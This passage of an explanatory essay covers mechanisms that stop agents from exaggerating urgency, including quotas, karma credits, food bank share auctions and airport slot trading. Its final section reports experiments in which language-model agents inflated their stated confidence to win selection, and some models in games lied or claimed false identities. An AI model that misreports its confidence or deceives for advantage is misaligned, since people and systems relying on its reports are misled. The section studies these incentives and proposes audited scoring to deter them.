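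A false claim of 9 reduces the urgency served by 1 on average, because the claimant gains 0.5 and the other agent loses 1.5. A false claim of 1 reduces it by 3, because the claimant loses 4.5 and the other agent gains 1.5. The two errors are equally common on average, so the mean loss per false claim is 2.

| Meetings | Urgent claims per agent | Forced false claims per agent | Share of claims | Average urgency served |
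|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 15.8% | 3.87 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.17 | 5.4% | 4.28 |
| 400 | 100 | 6.9 | 1.7% | 4.43 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 0.55% | 4.48 |

A coin toss serves 3, and linking just four meetings achieves more than half of the possible improvement over that. The number of forced false claims grows with the square root of the number of meetings, so with 100 times as many meetings, the share of claims that are forced and false falls to about a tenth of what it was.

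Jackson and Sonnenschein give the same square-root rate as a general bound. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a related bound on the number of lies, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* shows that permitting a slightly richer set of claims makes the loss shrink exponentially.

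People also respond to such limits in the laboratory. In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2012), people played a simple voting game knowing only their own preferences. When players met at random, they overwhelmingly exaggerated how strongly they felt, which was their best strategy whatever the others did. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism, which sets such limits, achieved nearly all of the possible efficiency gains.

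Engelmann and Grimm also let players meet repeatedly without a quota, to see whether they would develop a similar arrangement themselves. Honesty and efficiency improved significantly only when players could choose their partners. Cars that meet at a crossing cannot choose each other, so they would probably need someone to enforce a quota.

### Who decides how large the quota is?

To set a quota, the designer has to know how often each agent's need is urgent. Suppose two agents with the same quota meet so often that luck hardly matters, and the right quota allows urgent claims in 25% of meetings. The average urgency served is then 4.5. If the quota is 40%, the agents use the spare claims when their needs aren't urgent, and the average falls to 4.2. If it is 10%, they have to hide some urgent needs, and the average falls to 3.6. Both quotas are off by 15 percentage points, but the smaller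 one lowers the average three times as much, so a designer who is unsure should err towards a larger quota.

If agent A alone persuades the designer that it is urgent half of the time and gets a matching quota, its average gain rises from 2.25 to 2.375 per meeting, while agent B's falls to 1.875. A has no reason to lie about individual meetings except to use up its quota, but it has a good reason to lie when the designer sets the quota, as the wartime agencies did when they asked for steel.

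The designer could try to learn the right frequencies from the agents' reports. Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022), in *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents*, study this problem when each agent must receive a set share of the items over many rounds. They show that a fixed share doesn't make reports honest. Suppose two agents each get half of the items, and each item's value to each agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both report honestly and the higher report wins, each gains 1/3 per round on average.

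One agent can do better by reporting 1 whenever its value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It still receives only half of the items, but it now wins every item it values above 0.5, even when the other agent values that item more. It gains 3/8 per round, and the other agent's gain falls to 1/4. A quota of the kind Jackson and Sonnenschein propose would prevent this by limiting how often an agent can report each level.

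Yin and colleagues instead compare each agent's reports with everyone else's. For every possible value, their program calculates the share of reports at or below it, both for the agent and for the others. If the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold, the program stops the whole allocation. The liar in the example reports 0 half of the time, while an honest agent almost never reports exactly 0, so the gap approaches 50 percentage points. Meanwhile, the program uses the reports to improve its allocation rule, which it updates after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.

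With high probability, no agent can gain much by lying if the others are honest. But the method assumes that all agents have the same kind of needs, so it can't tell an agent that really has more emergencies apart from one that is lying. If all agents inflate their reports equally, there is no gap to detect. Stopping the allocation punishes honest agents along with the one that triggered the alarm.

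### Exaggerated demand for shared computers

Departments that pool their computers face a related problem, since each can overstate how many machines it needs. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) models agents that each contribute some machines and report their demand in every round. Each machine is worth a lot to an agent until its true demand is met. Extra machines are worth a little, for example because they can run second copies of tasks in case the first ones fail.

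Many schedulers use *max-min fairness*, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible but gives no machine to an agent that says it has enough while another needs more. Suppose two agents contribute one machine each. One needs two machines and the other needs none. If both are honest, the first gets both machines. If the second falsely reports that it needs one, it gets a machine that is worth a little to it and a lot to the first.

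Schedulers can also apply the rule to each agent's total over time, but this can reward an agent for asking for less than it needs. Suppose three agents contribute one machine each and share them for three rounds. Agent A needs all three machines in every round, B needs them in the first and third rounds, and C only in the second. If A is honest, it gets 3.375 machines in total, counting a half chance of a machine as half a machine. If A reports no demand in the first round, B takes all three. By the third round A has received much less than B, so A gets more in that round and ends up with 3.75 in total.

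Freeman and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be both truthful and fully efficient when spare machines have some value. Their mechanism, *flexible lending*, uses tokens and gives up some efficiency so that honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. It guarantees each agent at least half the value it would get from its own machines. In simulations with real and synthetic data, agents got at least 98% of the value they would get from their own machines, and on average 15 times that value.

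### Running out of claims

Bad luck can exhaust an honest agent's quota. Over 40 meetings in the running example, 42% of agents have more than 10 urgent needs, and about one in 18 has 15 or more. An agent that has used up its urgent claims has to claim 1 for any further urgent need, which lowers its chance of winning against an honest opponent from 87.5% to 37.5%. The average loss across many meetings may be small, but a single loss can still be serious if the need is a medical emergency.

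A designer can allow exceptions to the quota. The War Production Board, for instance, issued "overriding directives" that put specific deliveries, such as parts for escort vessels, ahead of all other orders. But exceptions can spread as ratings did. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, officials began to allocate materials directly to orders that claimants insisted on filling no matter what. They eventually did this for so many programmes that little was left for the rated orders. An operator that allows exceptions therefore needs another way to limit them, such as an audit or a fee.

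Jackson and Sonnenschein let an unlucky agent withdraw after seeing the result, but only from all the linked decisions at once. An agent that could withdraw from only some decisions might lie and then reject just the outcomes it disliked. Withdrawal protects an agent that would be better off outside the scheme, but it doesn't help a car that still has to get through the crossing.

Claims also become less informative near the end of a period. Suppose agents learn how urgent each meeting is only when it arrives. In the running example, they still do best to be honest at first, because a claim saved on a calm day is worth at least as much later. But an agent with three claims left and three meetings to go will claim 9 in all three. In the final meeting, an agent claims 9 if it has a claim left and 1 if it doesn't, regardless of its urgency, so the arbiter does no better by following the claims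 than by choosing at random.

With more levels of urgency, an agent's remaining quota can also affect its claims earlier in the period. An agent with plenty of claims left might use one on a moderate need that it would otherwise have understated. An impatient agent may also use its claims too soon because it gives little weight to later needs. A longer period reduces the share of meetings near the end, but makes an agent that runs out early wait longer for new claims. A quota that refills continuously would have no fixed deadline.

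### Promising future service

*Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) replaces the quota with promises about future allocations. The planner tracks each agent's *promised utility*, the total benefit the agent can expect from then on. A higher claim improves the agent's chance of getting the resource now but reduces its promised utility.

The promises determine each agent's weight. The planner multiplies each claim by the agent's weight and serves the highest result. For example, B might have a weight of 0.8 because it has made many high claims, while A has a weight of 1. A's claim of 5 then beats B's claim of 6, because 6 × 0.8 is 4.8. Some of these decisions are inefficient, but they make earlier claims more accurate.

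In the running example, a claim of 9 could lower an agent's promised utility by 1.5 and raise the other agent's by the same amount. That would deter a calm agent from claiming 9, but not an urgent one. The planner could later deliver the 1.5 by giving the other agent three meetings in which both agents are calm, instead of tossing a coin. Each of these meetings is worth an extra 0.5 to that agent, with no loss of efficiency.

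Honesty in every round is an equilibrium of Balseiro and colleagues' mechanism, which is not always true of a quota when agents learn their needs over time. The mechanism's efficiency also improves faster than a quota's as agents become more patient. Let β be the weight an agent gives to a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now. With two agents, the mechanism's loss of efficiency shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, and Balseiro and colleagues prove that no mechanism can improve on this rate. The loss under a quota shrinks at best in proportion to the square root of 1 − β. If β rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the loss falls to about a hundredth of its earlier size under the mechanism but only to about a tenth under a quota.

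Every equilibrium under a quota, however, becomes efficient as agents grow more patient, whereas Balseiro and colleagues show this for their mechanism only when agents are honest. Their planner also has to know how each agent's needs vary, calculate the utility it promises each agent, and keep those promises as long as the agents keep meeting. Balseiro and colleagues compare the promises to scrip, a private currency, because an agent's promised utility falls when it gets the resource, while the others' rises.

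## Can agents earn priority by giving way?

Agents can earn priority by giving way if those that go first transfer credits to those that wait. An agent that falsely claims urgency then has fewer credits left for when its need is urgent. Unlike Balseiro and colleagues' planner, the operator doesn't need to know how often any agent's needs are urgent, because the agents' balances record what each is owed.

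### How karma works

In the karma mechanism of Elokda and colleagues, each agent holds a whole number of credits. When two agents want the same resource, each submits a sealed bid of no more than its balance. The higher bidder gets the resource and pays its bid, with ties settled by a coin toss. The payment goes either to the losing agent or into a pool that the operator shares out among all agents. Each agent then takes its new balance into its next conflict, usually with a different opponent.

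Suppose agents A, B and C start with 9 credits each, and the operator divides every payment equally among all three, including the winner.

| Round | Conflict | Bids | Payment | Balances of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A urgent, B calm | A 6, B 1 | A pays 6 | 5, 11, 11 |
| 2 | B urgent, C calm | B 6, C 1 | B pays 6 | 7, 7, 13 |
| 3 | A calm, C calm | A 1, C 3 | C pays 3 | 8, 8, 11 |
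| 4 | A urgent, C calm | A 6, C 3 | A pays 6 | 4, 10, 13 |

The three balances always add up to 27. In the third round both agents were calm, and C won because it had built up credits while others went first. Karma therefore produces a kind of turn-taking even when no agent is in a hurry.

If A had bid 6 in the third round, it would have won something worth 1 to it and started the fourth round with only 3 credits. Assuming C still bid 3, A could at best have tied, which would have given it a 50% chance of winning something worth 9. Over the two rounds, A would have gained 5.5 on average instead of 9.

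### Why agents save their credits

Credits buy nothing outside the mechanism, so they are valuable only because they help an agent win later conflicts. An agent chooses the bid with the highest total of

urgency × chance of winning + β × expected value of later conflicts,

where β is again the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. The value of later conflicts depends on how many credits the agent has left and how urgent it expects to be.

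Suppose winning would use up credits that would be worth 3 to an agent later. A calm agent gains only 1 by winning, so it should bid less and keep the credits, while an urgent agent gains 9 and should spend them. The credits work like a fee between 1 and 9, but the designer doesn't have to set it. If all urgencies doubled, later conflicts would be worth twice as much, and so would each credit, so the agents would bid as before.

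To predict the bids, Elokda and colleagues look for a *stationary equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by bidding differently, given the balances and bidding habits of the others. Those habits also keep the spread of balances the same from round to round. Individual agents still gain and lose credits, but the share of agents with, say, 5 credits stays constant, so the best way to bid doesn't change either. They prove that such an equilibrium exists for any average balance, but leave open whether there is only one and whether agents that learn from experience would reach it.

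The calculated equilibrium was for agents whose urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10. They usually had some warning of high urgency, like a traveller who knows about tomorrow's flight. They had 10 credits on average and a β of 0.98. In equilibrium, agents bid sparingly even with plenty of credits, and bid more when their urgency was high. Agents that were short of credits and expected high urgency the next day bid nothing.

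A karma bid is not a truthful report of urgency, because it also depends on how many credits the agent has. An agent with 3 credits can bid no more than 3 in an emergency, while one with 15 might bid 4 when its need isn't urgent. Elokda and colleagues argue that efficiency doesn't require truthful bids, as long as agents with urgent needs usually outbid those without.

### Patient and impatient agents

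In Elokda and colleagues' simulations, patient agents came close to the efficiency of an all-knowing planner and were far more efficient than a coin toss. It made little difference whether the karma the winner gave up went to its opponent or was shared among everyone. Karma also spread access much more evenly than the planner did.

Completely impatient agents (β = 0) bid all their credits every time. If the winner's bid goes to its opponent, the richer agent in each conflict wins and the poorer one ends up with both balances. Eventually one agent holds all the credits, the others can bid only zero, and a coin toss decides almost every conflict.

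Sharing each payment among everyone prevents this, because agents with empty accounts soon have credits again. At a β of 0.7, it also left fewer urgent agents without enough credits to outbid calm ones. But somebody has to collect the payments and share them out, whereas two agents can pay each other directly.

Extreme patience causes a different problem. With a β of 1, agents bid 1 when urgent and 0 when calm, however many credits they had. These bids look like honest reports of urgency, and the results were efficient. But many urgent agents had no credits, and some agents got the resource much more often than others.

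### Four hundred people bidding karma

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues tested the mechanism on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They split the participants into 20 groups of 20, and each group played 50 rounds after five practice rounds. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired participants at random and told them only their own urgency and balance. They then had ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the credits they had bid, which the software shared among the group. Higher scores earned participants more money.

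Half of the groups had the urgencies of the running example. In the other half, urgency was 5 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 3. Within each half, five groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, and five could bid only zero or half of their balance. The table shows how much more urgency the groups served, on average, than expected from a coin toss.

| Urgency | Best possible gain | Gain with two possible bids | Gain with any bid |
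|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (probability 0.25) or 1 | 50% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 (probability 0.5) or 1 | 33% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups beat the coin toss, but the gains were only about 15% to 21% of what was possible. In the running example, a gain of 10.7% would raise the average urgency served from 3 with a coin toss to 3.3, while a planner would reach 4.5. Limiting participants to two bids did not significantly change the gains.

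Elokda and colleagues report that about 90% of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked participants by how well they did and compared each tenth with the same tenth in a simulated lottery, where some people also have bad luck. Only the lowest tenth did worse than in the lottery, and it consisted largely of people who had stopped playing. (There were 23 of them in all.)

This does not mean that 90% of participants scored more than they could have expected from a coin toss. The median participant in the third-lowest tenth scored 2% less than that, although the same tenth in the lottery scored 13% less on average. The comparison was also unplanned. The researchers had registered a different measure of fairness in advance, but dropped it because it would rate a scheme as fair if everyone did equally badly.

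The participants' main mistake was bidding too much when calm. The median bid was 3 in calm rounds and 4 in urgent ones. Participants whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium bid achieved almost the full gain, and those who were two credits off achieved about half. The lowest-scoring 10% of participants bid about the same whether they were urgent or not.

Training seems to help. Twenty-eight graduate students from a game theory course played with urgencies of 5 and 1 and chose their bids freely. Their median gain was 37%, close to the equilibrium level, compared with 13% for the online participants under the same rules. Elokda and colleagues suggest that people could decide whether to bid and leave the amount to a program.

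They also simulated a quota that allowed half or twice the right number of urgent claims. It achieved about half the possible gain, more than the online participants achieved with karma. But the simulated agents were as honest as the quota allowed, and real people might not have been.

### How American food banks bid for food

Feeding America, a nonprofit, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how it replaced a queue with a credit system in 2005. Prendergast was on the committee that designed the credit system.

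Under Feeding America's old system, the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area was offered the next truckload first. It had four to six hours to accept, and if it refused, the load still counted as food it had received. Feeding America knew little about what the food banks already had, and it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when the warehouse there was full of them.

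Food banks now bid for truckloads with credits called shares, in sealed auctions held twice each weekday. The winner gives up the shares it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, giving more to those with more poor people in their area. It chose not to use real money because food banks that were good at raising funds could have outbid the others.

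Several rules protect small food banks. They can borrow shares for an expensive load, and two or more can bid together and split a truckload. Food banks can also earn up to 2,000 shares by bidding less than zero to take food that nobody wants. A committee can grant extra shares for needs that the formula misses, such as when a large local factory closes.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also got their food from closer by, which saved another $16 million a year. The old queue had provided about the same weight of food for every client, but under the new system small food banks got 72% more per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, though other causes may explain part of that increase because the whole network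 switched at once.

These results show that organisations can use such credits successfully for years. They are weaker evidence about urgency, because food banks differ in what they need as well as when they need it. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its shares for cereal, which would improve the allocation even if no food bank's need were ever urgent.

### What an agent can secure against hostile opponents

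The equilibrium results assume that the other agents bid in their own interest. Other research studies how well an agent can do regardless of how the others behave, even if they conspire against it. Success is measured against the agent's *ideal utility*, the most it could gain per round if it could choose which rounds to take the resource, up to its *fair share* of rounds.

Suppose four agents with the urgencies of the running example share one machine, each with a fair share of a quarter. An agent would ideally use the machine in exactly the quarter of rounds when it is urgent, so its ideal utility is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 per round. A lottery would give it 3/4 = 0.75, a third of the ideal.

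With credits, the agent can secure half of the ideal. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises a simple argument for this by Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, each agent starts with 250 credits, nobody gets credits back, and the minimum price is 2 credits. The agent bids 2 whenever its need is urgent, which happens in about 250 rounds.

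The other three agents have 750 credits between them, so they can take at most 375 rounds. They can't tell when our agent is urgent, so about 156 of its 250 urgent rounds remain available. It has enough credits to take 125 of these, which is half of its ideal.

This guarantee matters most when many agents share a resource. With only two agents, each has a fair share of half and an ideal utility of 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Half of that is 1.25, less than the 1.5 each would get from a coin toss.

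If an agent always bids the same amount, its opponents know exactly how much they need to bid to beat it. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, therefore have the agent choose its bid at random between 0 and about 2.41 when its urgency is high. This secures 59% of the ideal. They prove that no agent can secure more than 60% in this auction if it draws its bids from the same distribution every time.

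*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) passed that limit with simpler bidding. Agents only say whether they want the resource, and a lottery chooses among those that do. The winner pays more when more agents ask: 1.33 credits if it alone asked, 1.78 if two did, and 2 if three did. An agent that asks only in its most urgent rounds, up to its fair share of all rounds, secures 62.5% of its ideal.

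No mechanism can guarantee every agent more than about 63%, because agents sometimes need the resource at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each need it in only a random 1% of rounds. No agent needs it in 37% of rounds, so even an all-knowing planner could meet only about 63% of the needs.

A strategy that is safe against hostile opponents may not be the best one against ordinary opponents. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues designed the first mechanism in which one simple strategy works well against both. Each agent has a limited number of requests, and fixed probabilities determine who wins when several ask at once. An agent that asks only in its most urgent rounds secures half of its ideal whatever the others do. If all agents do this, each gets at least 63%, and over many rounds none can gain noticeably by changing its own strategy. Raising the prices in the lottery mechanism by about 2% makes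 its strategy an equilibrium too. That strategy then secures 61% of an agent's ideal against hostile opponents and 63% when all agents use it.

### Comparing an agent only with itself

Ideal utility avoids the question of whether one agent's 9 equals another's. If an agent measured its urgency as 90 and 10 instead of 9 and 1, its ideal and actual gains would both be ten times as large, so its percentage would not change. Lin and colleagues say that agents' values are not comparable without money, so maximising their sum has no clear meaning. Somebody still has to decide each agent's fair share.

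Elokda and colleagues recommend judging karma by *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the agents' long-run gains instead of adding them. Making one agent's gains ten times as large would make the product ten times as large under every allocation, so the best allocation would stay the same. They show that the equilibrium of a karma system maximises this product under certain conditions.

Resources that several agents can use at once, such as telescope data, need a different standard, because agents may understate their interest and rely on others to secure the resource. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask whether any group could make all its members better off by using its combined fair share. They give each agent a budget of credits and show that there is an equilibrium in which no group could do much better on its own,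 although the possible gain grows slowly with the number of agents.

### Agents that are always urgent

Karma does not give more access to agents that are urgent more often. In an example from Elokda and colleagues, a needier minority won 68% of its conflicts under an all-knowing planner but only 44% under karma, where the other agents won 51%. An agent therefore can't gain by pretending to be urgent every day, but karma also doesn't help an agent that really is.

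The operator can give needier agents more credits, as Feeding America does. Agents then have a reason to exaggerate their general level of need, as they would when asking for a larger quota. Feeding America's formula relies on the number of poor people in each area, which a food bank can't easily change.

### Newcomers, visitors and hoarders

A newcomer with no credits has to give way until it earns some, even if it has an emergency on its first day. Giving newcomers a starting balance solves this, but an agent that has spent all its credits can then leave and return under a new name. Letting newcomers borrow has the same weakness, because they might leave without repaying.

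Visitors are a problem even if they are honest about who they are. An agent that expects only one conflict has no reason to save, so it should bid its whole balance whether it is urgent or not. A crossing used mainly by visitors would therefore work much like the simulation with completely impatient agents. Participants in the online experiment also knew when it would end, but they did about as well in the second half as in the first.

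Some agents may save too much. When half of the simulated agents had a β of 0.7 and the other half a more patient 0.99, the patient agents built up larger balances and won somewhat more often. A small tax on balances, with the proceeds shared equally among all agents, reduced the gap. The tax was 0.005 times the square of the balance, so an agent with 10 credits paid 0.5 and one with 20 paid 2. Feeding America uses a limit instead. According to Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017), a food bank that has saved a certain number of shares receives no more in the nightly distribution.

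### Credits for airport slots

The choice of starting balances can change the results considerably, as a recent proposal for airports shows. Bad weather can reduce the number of planes able to land below the number of landing slots that airlines already hold. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting airlines trade the remaining slots for credits that they can use only in later trades.

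Suppose an airline has 5 slots in an hour when capacity falls from 52 landings to 39. Its entitlement shrinks in proportion, to 3.75 slots. If the price is 4 credits per slot, the airline can land 5 planes and pay 1.25 × 4 = 5 credits, or land 3 and receive 0.75 × 4 = 3 credits. It can use those credits in a later hour, when its planes may be carrying more passengers with connections to catch.

Kim and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always achieve four goals at once: an efficient result, honest reports, no loss for any airline that takes part, and no fall in the share of credits held by airlines that don't trade. The same difficulty arises when agents trade definite places in a queue.

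The proposal guarantees the last two goals and tries to limit the gains from lying. It divides the airlines into groups, finds a price for each group, and charges everyone the lowest price. This may give an airline less influence over the price it pays, although each airline's report can matter more within a smaller group.

Kim and colleagues simulated the market using the schedule for San Francisco airport on 20 August 2026, which had 591 arrivals by 52 airlines. In the mild case, capacity fell by a quarter for four hours. In the severe case, no planes could land for two hours, and capacity fell by half for the next five. The table compares the current procedure, which assigns the remaining slots in the order of the schedule, with four ways of handing out the first credits.

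| Rule | Cost, mild case | Cost, severe case | Flights cancelled, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current procedure | $72,200 | $6.08 million | 30 |
| Equal credits for each airline | $42,500 | $5.00 million | 51 |
| Credits by cost of delay | $25,900 | $5.40 million | 34 |
| Credits by number of seats | $29,800 | $5.35 million | 31 |
| Credits by number of flights | $27,100 | $5.65 million | 33 |

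Trading reduced the total cost in every case. Equal credits gave the lowest cost in the severe case, but only through many more flight cancellations, which the simulation costed only as a refund of $305 per passenger. Airlines also have to rebook passengers and move crews and aircraft, so the true cost would be higher. The simulated airlines bid according to their own costs, so these figures do not show what would happen if airlines tried to manipulate the price.

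### Extra accounts

An agent can cheat a credit system by opening several accounts. Suppose 100 agents have one account each, and the operator divides 150 credits equally among the accounts each round, so each account receives 1.5. If one agent opens four more accounts, there are 104, and each account receives 1.44 credits. That agent now collects 7.2 credits per round instead of 1.5, while every other agent loses only about 4% of its income.

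Banning transfers between accounts would not stop the cheat, which could enter each conflict with whichever of its accounts had the most credits. If all the other agents also opened four extra accounts, everyone would be back where they started. Agents that can open accounts freely therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as agents that can claim urgency freely.

If winners pay their opponents instead, an idle account earns nothing. But an account can earn credits by entering conflicts over things its owner doesn't need, bidding zero and collecting the winner's payment. This is hard at a crossing, where each account needs a car, but a program can request machine time it has no use for.

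The guarantees against hostile opponents hold even if one owner controls all the other accounts, but they only promise a percentage of the agent's own ideal utility. In the example with four agents, if one opponent opens four extra accounts and the operator divides the credits equally among all eight, our agent's fair share falls from a quarter to an eighth, and its ideal utility falls from 2.25 to 1.125 per round. The mechanism still secures half of the ideal, which is now only 0.56 per round.

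One remedy is to tie each account to something hard to duplicate, such as the certificate in a vehicle's radio unit. Another is to base credits on a measure that doesn't grow when an owner splits in two. If a food bank split in two, its area would still have the same number of poor people, so the two halves would receive no more shares in total. An airline could gain credits by registering a subsidiary if every airline received the same amount, but not if the operator based credits on seats or flights.

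## Do AI agents overstate their claims, and what makes them stop?

Language models overstate their claims when doing so gets them a place and carries no penalty, and they mostly stop once the rules remove the benefit. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which models reported how relevant their work was, not how urgent. In other experiments, agents that share a budget or a calendar on behalf of different people often fail to act on an urgent need.

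### Early experiments

Researchers first saw such behaviour in small neural networks. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each program had its own private values for the items. After practising for reward, some programs feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession, although nobody had designed them to do this.

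A year later, Kris Cao and colleagues let learning programs send each other messages without penalty while they negotiated. When each program earned a reward only for its own share, the messages carried no information, as the theory of cheap talk predicts for rivals. The messages became informative when the programs earned a reward for their joint total.

Language models can deceive in games they have not practised. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which models claimed false identities and invented stories to eliminate rivals. It also reports that the models' actions often did not match their beliefs. Such contests do not show how often models would lie to get a shared resource.

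### Confidence that wins a place

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with groups of six agents, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found documents to answer a web query and reported its confidence that they were relevant, as a probability. The platform used only the documents from the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

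For each of 200 queries, Zhou and colleagues held the agents' material constant and recorded their initial confidence. They then asked each agent to report again under three payoffs. The last column of the table covers only agents whose initial confidence was too low to win a place.

| Payoff | Average rise in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
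| Benefit for winning a place | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

Models answer the same question inconsistently, so the second report differed from the first by 0.185 on average even without any payoff. Zhou and colleagues measured the rises against this baseline. The payoff led nearly every agent that would have lost to raise its claim enough to win. The accuracy score reduced the average exaggeration by two thirds, but about half of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

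### Why small lies still pay

The experiment used the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how accurate a stated probability is. It equals 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the material is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If an agent believes that the probability is q but reports r, it expects a squared difference of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

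The agent can't change the first term on the right, so it minimises the total by reporting r = q. An exaggeration of size d costs it d² on average. If the score has weight η and a place is worth b, an exaggeration that wins a place pays when

b > η × d².

Suppose an agent's confidence is 0.60 and it needs just over 0.65 to win. It has to overstate its confidence by about 0.05, which brings a penalty of 0.0025η, where η is the penalty's weight. If a place is worth 1, the weight has to be above 400 to deter the lie. If the agent needs only 0.61, the weight has to be above 10,000. The penalty shrinks with the square of the lie while the gain stays the same, so however large the weight, some agent may be close enough to the cutoff to gain from lying.

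In the experiment, the weight and the value of a place were both 1. No report can be wrong by more than 1, so an exaggeration that won a place almost always benefited the agent. Agents that calculated perfectly would have crossed the cutoff almost every time, but only about half did.

Some of this restraint may have come from agents not working out the payoffs. In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the same accuracy score, 75.3% of agents now crossed the cutoff. They could also see the competing reports they had to beat, so the calculations alone may not explain the increase.

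### A payment with four parts

Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism called *audited pivot scoring*, which adjusts each agent's payoff in four ways.

The platform first cancels the benefit of winning. If a place is worth 1 to an agent, the platform charges every winner 1, so winning brings no net gain in itself.

It also charges each winner for the harm its participation causes the others, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule does. Here the harm is the reported relevance they lose.

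Next, the platform audits a random selection of agents, including losers, to check whether their material was relevant. A winner whose material passes the audit earns the value of its place. If the platform audits one agent in ten, it multiplies this payment by ten, so the average payment stays the same.

The audited agents also receive the accuracy score, multiplied in the same way. Without this score, an agent would lose nothing by making a false report that didn't change who won. In one case, an agent with a confidence of 0.165 would have done equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.36.

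After the benefit cancels out, an agent's average payoff is

value of its place × its true confidence − harm to the others + η × its accuracy score.

Suppose agents A and B compete for one place worth 1, and η is 1. A's confidence is 0.60 and B reports 0.70. A can win the place by reporting slightly more than 0.70. It then expects to receive 0.60 from the audit but loses 0.70 for displacing B, and its accuracy score falls by 0.01. The table shows what A gains or loses by lying under four schemes.

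| Scheme | Change in A's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Benefit for winning only | +1 |
| Benefit and accuracy score | +0.99 |
| Cancelled benefit and accuracy score | −0.01 |
| Audited pivot scoring | −0.11 |

Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report gives an agent a higher average payoff than any other report, whatever the other agents report. Compensated scoring, the simpler scheme in the third row, has the same property. It follows work by Craig Boutilier from 2011 and is named for the way the platform offsets the benefit of winning. In this example, an agent that lies loses eleven times as much under the full mechanism as under compensated scoring, which matters if agents miscalculate.

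### How well it worked

Zhou and colleagues then had the models use three of these schemes. The tool again listed the expected payoff of each report but didn't mark the best one, and the models made the final choice.

| Scheme | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same winners and order as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
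| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes that cancelled the benefit of exaggerating almost eliminated exaggeration. The simpler scheme was better at choosing the right winners in the right order, by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. Under the full mechanism, slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff, and reports predicted relevance a little better.

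The main advantage of audited pivot scoring appeared when Zhou and colleagues replaced the models with a program that chose the report with the highest payoff. Both schemes always produced the right result when the payoffs were calculated perfectly. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs, the program's reports changed the outcome in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Raising the weight of the accuracy score eightfold made compensated scoring about as reliable as audited pivot scoring, but it also made the payments much more variable.

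The platform has to know exactly how much a place is worth to an agent. When its estimate was wrong by 5%, audited pivot scoring produced the right result in only 46.5% of cases, and compensated scoring in about 15%. Close to the cutoff, even a small leftover benefit makes lying worthwhile.

Rare audits also make payments less predictable. With an audit rate of 10%, an agent's payments varied 15 times as much as with full auditing in the web task, and 30 times as much in a second task about database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited nobody. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, so this risk doesn't affect their choices. It might matter a great deal to an owner who has to pay real money.

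The proof also assumes that agents can't change their material once they know the payoffs. It doesn't cover agents that collude, or benefits from outside the platform, such as a customer who pays an agent's owner whenever the agent wins a place. The payments may not add up to zero, so somebody may have to fund them.

### From relevance to urgency

The exaggeration probably carries over to urgency, since the models, like the agents in the running example, could win by giving a higher number and faced no penalty for it. The remedy is harder to apply to urgency.

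A platform can check whether a document is relevant even if it didn't use the document. There is often no comparable evidence of urgency, although an auditor may be able to check a deadline or a flight time.

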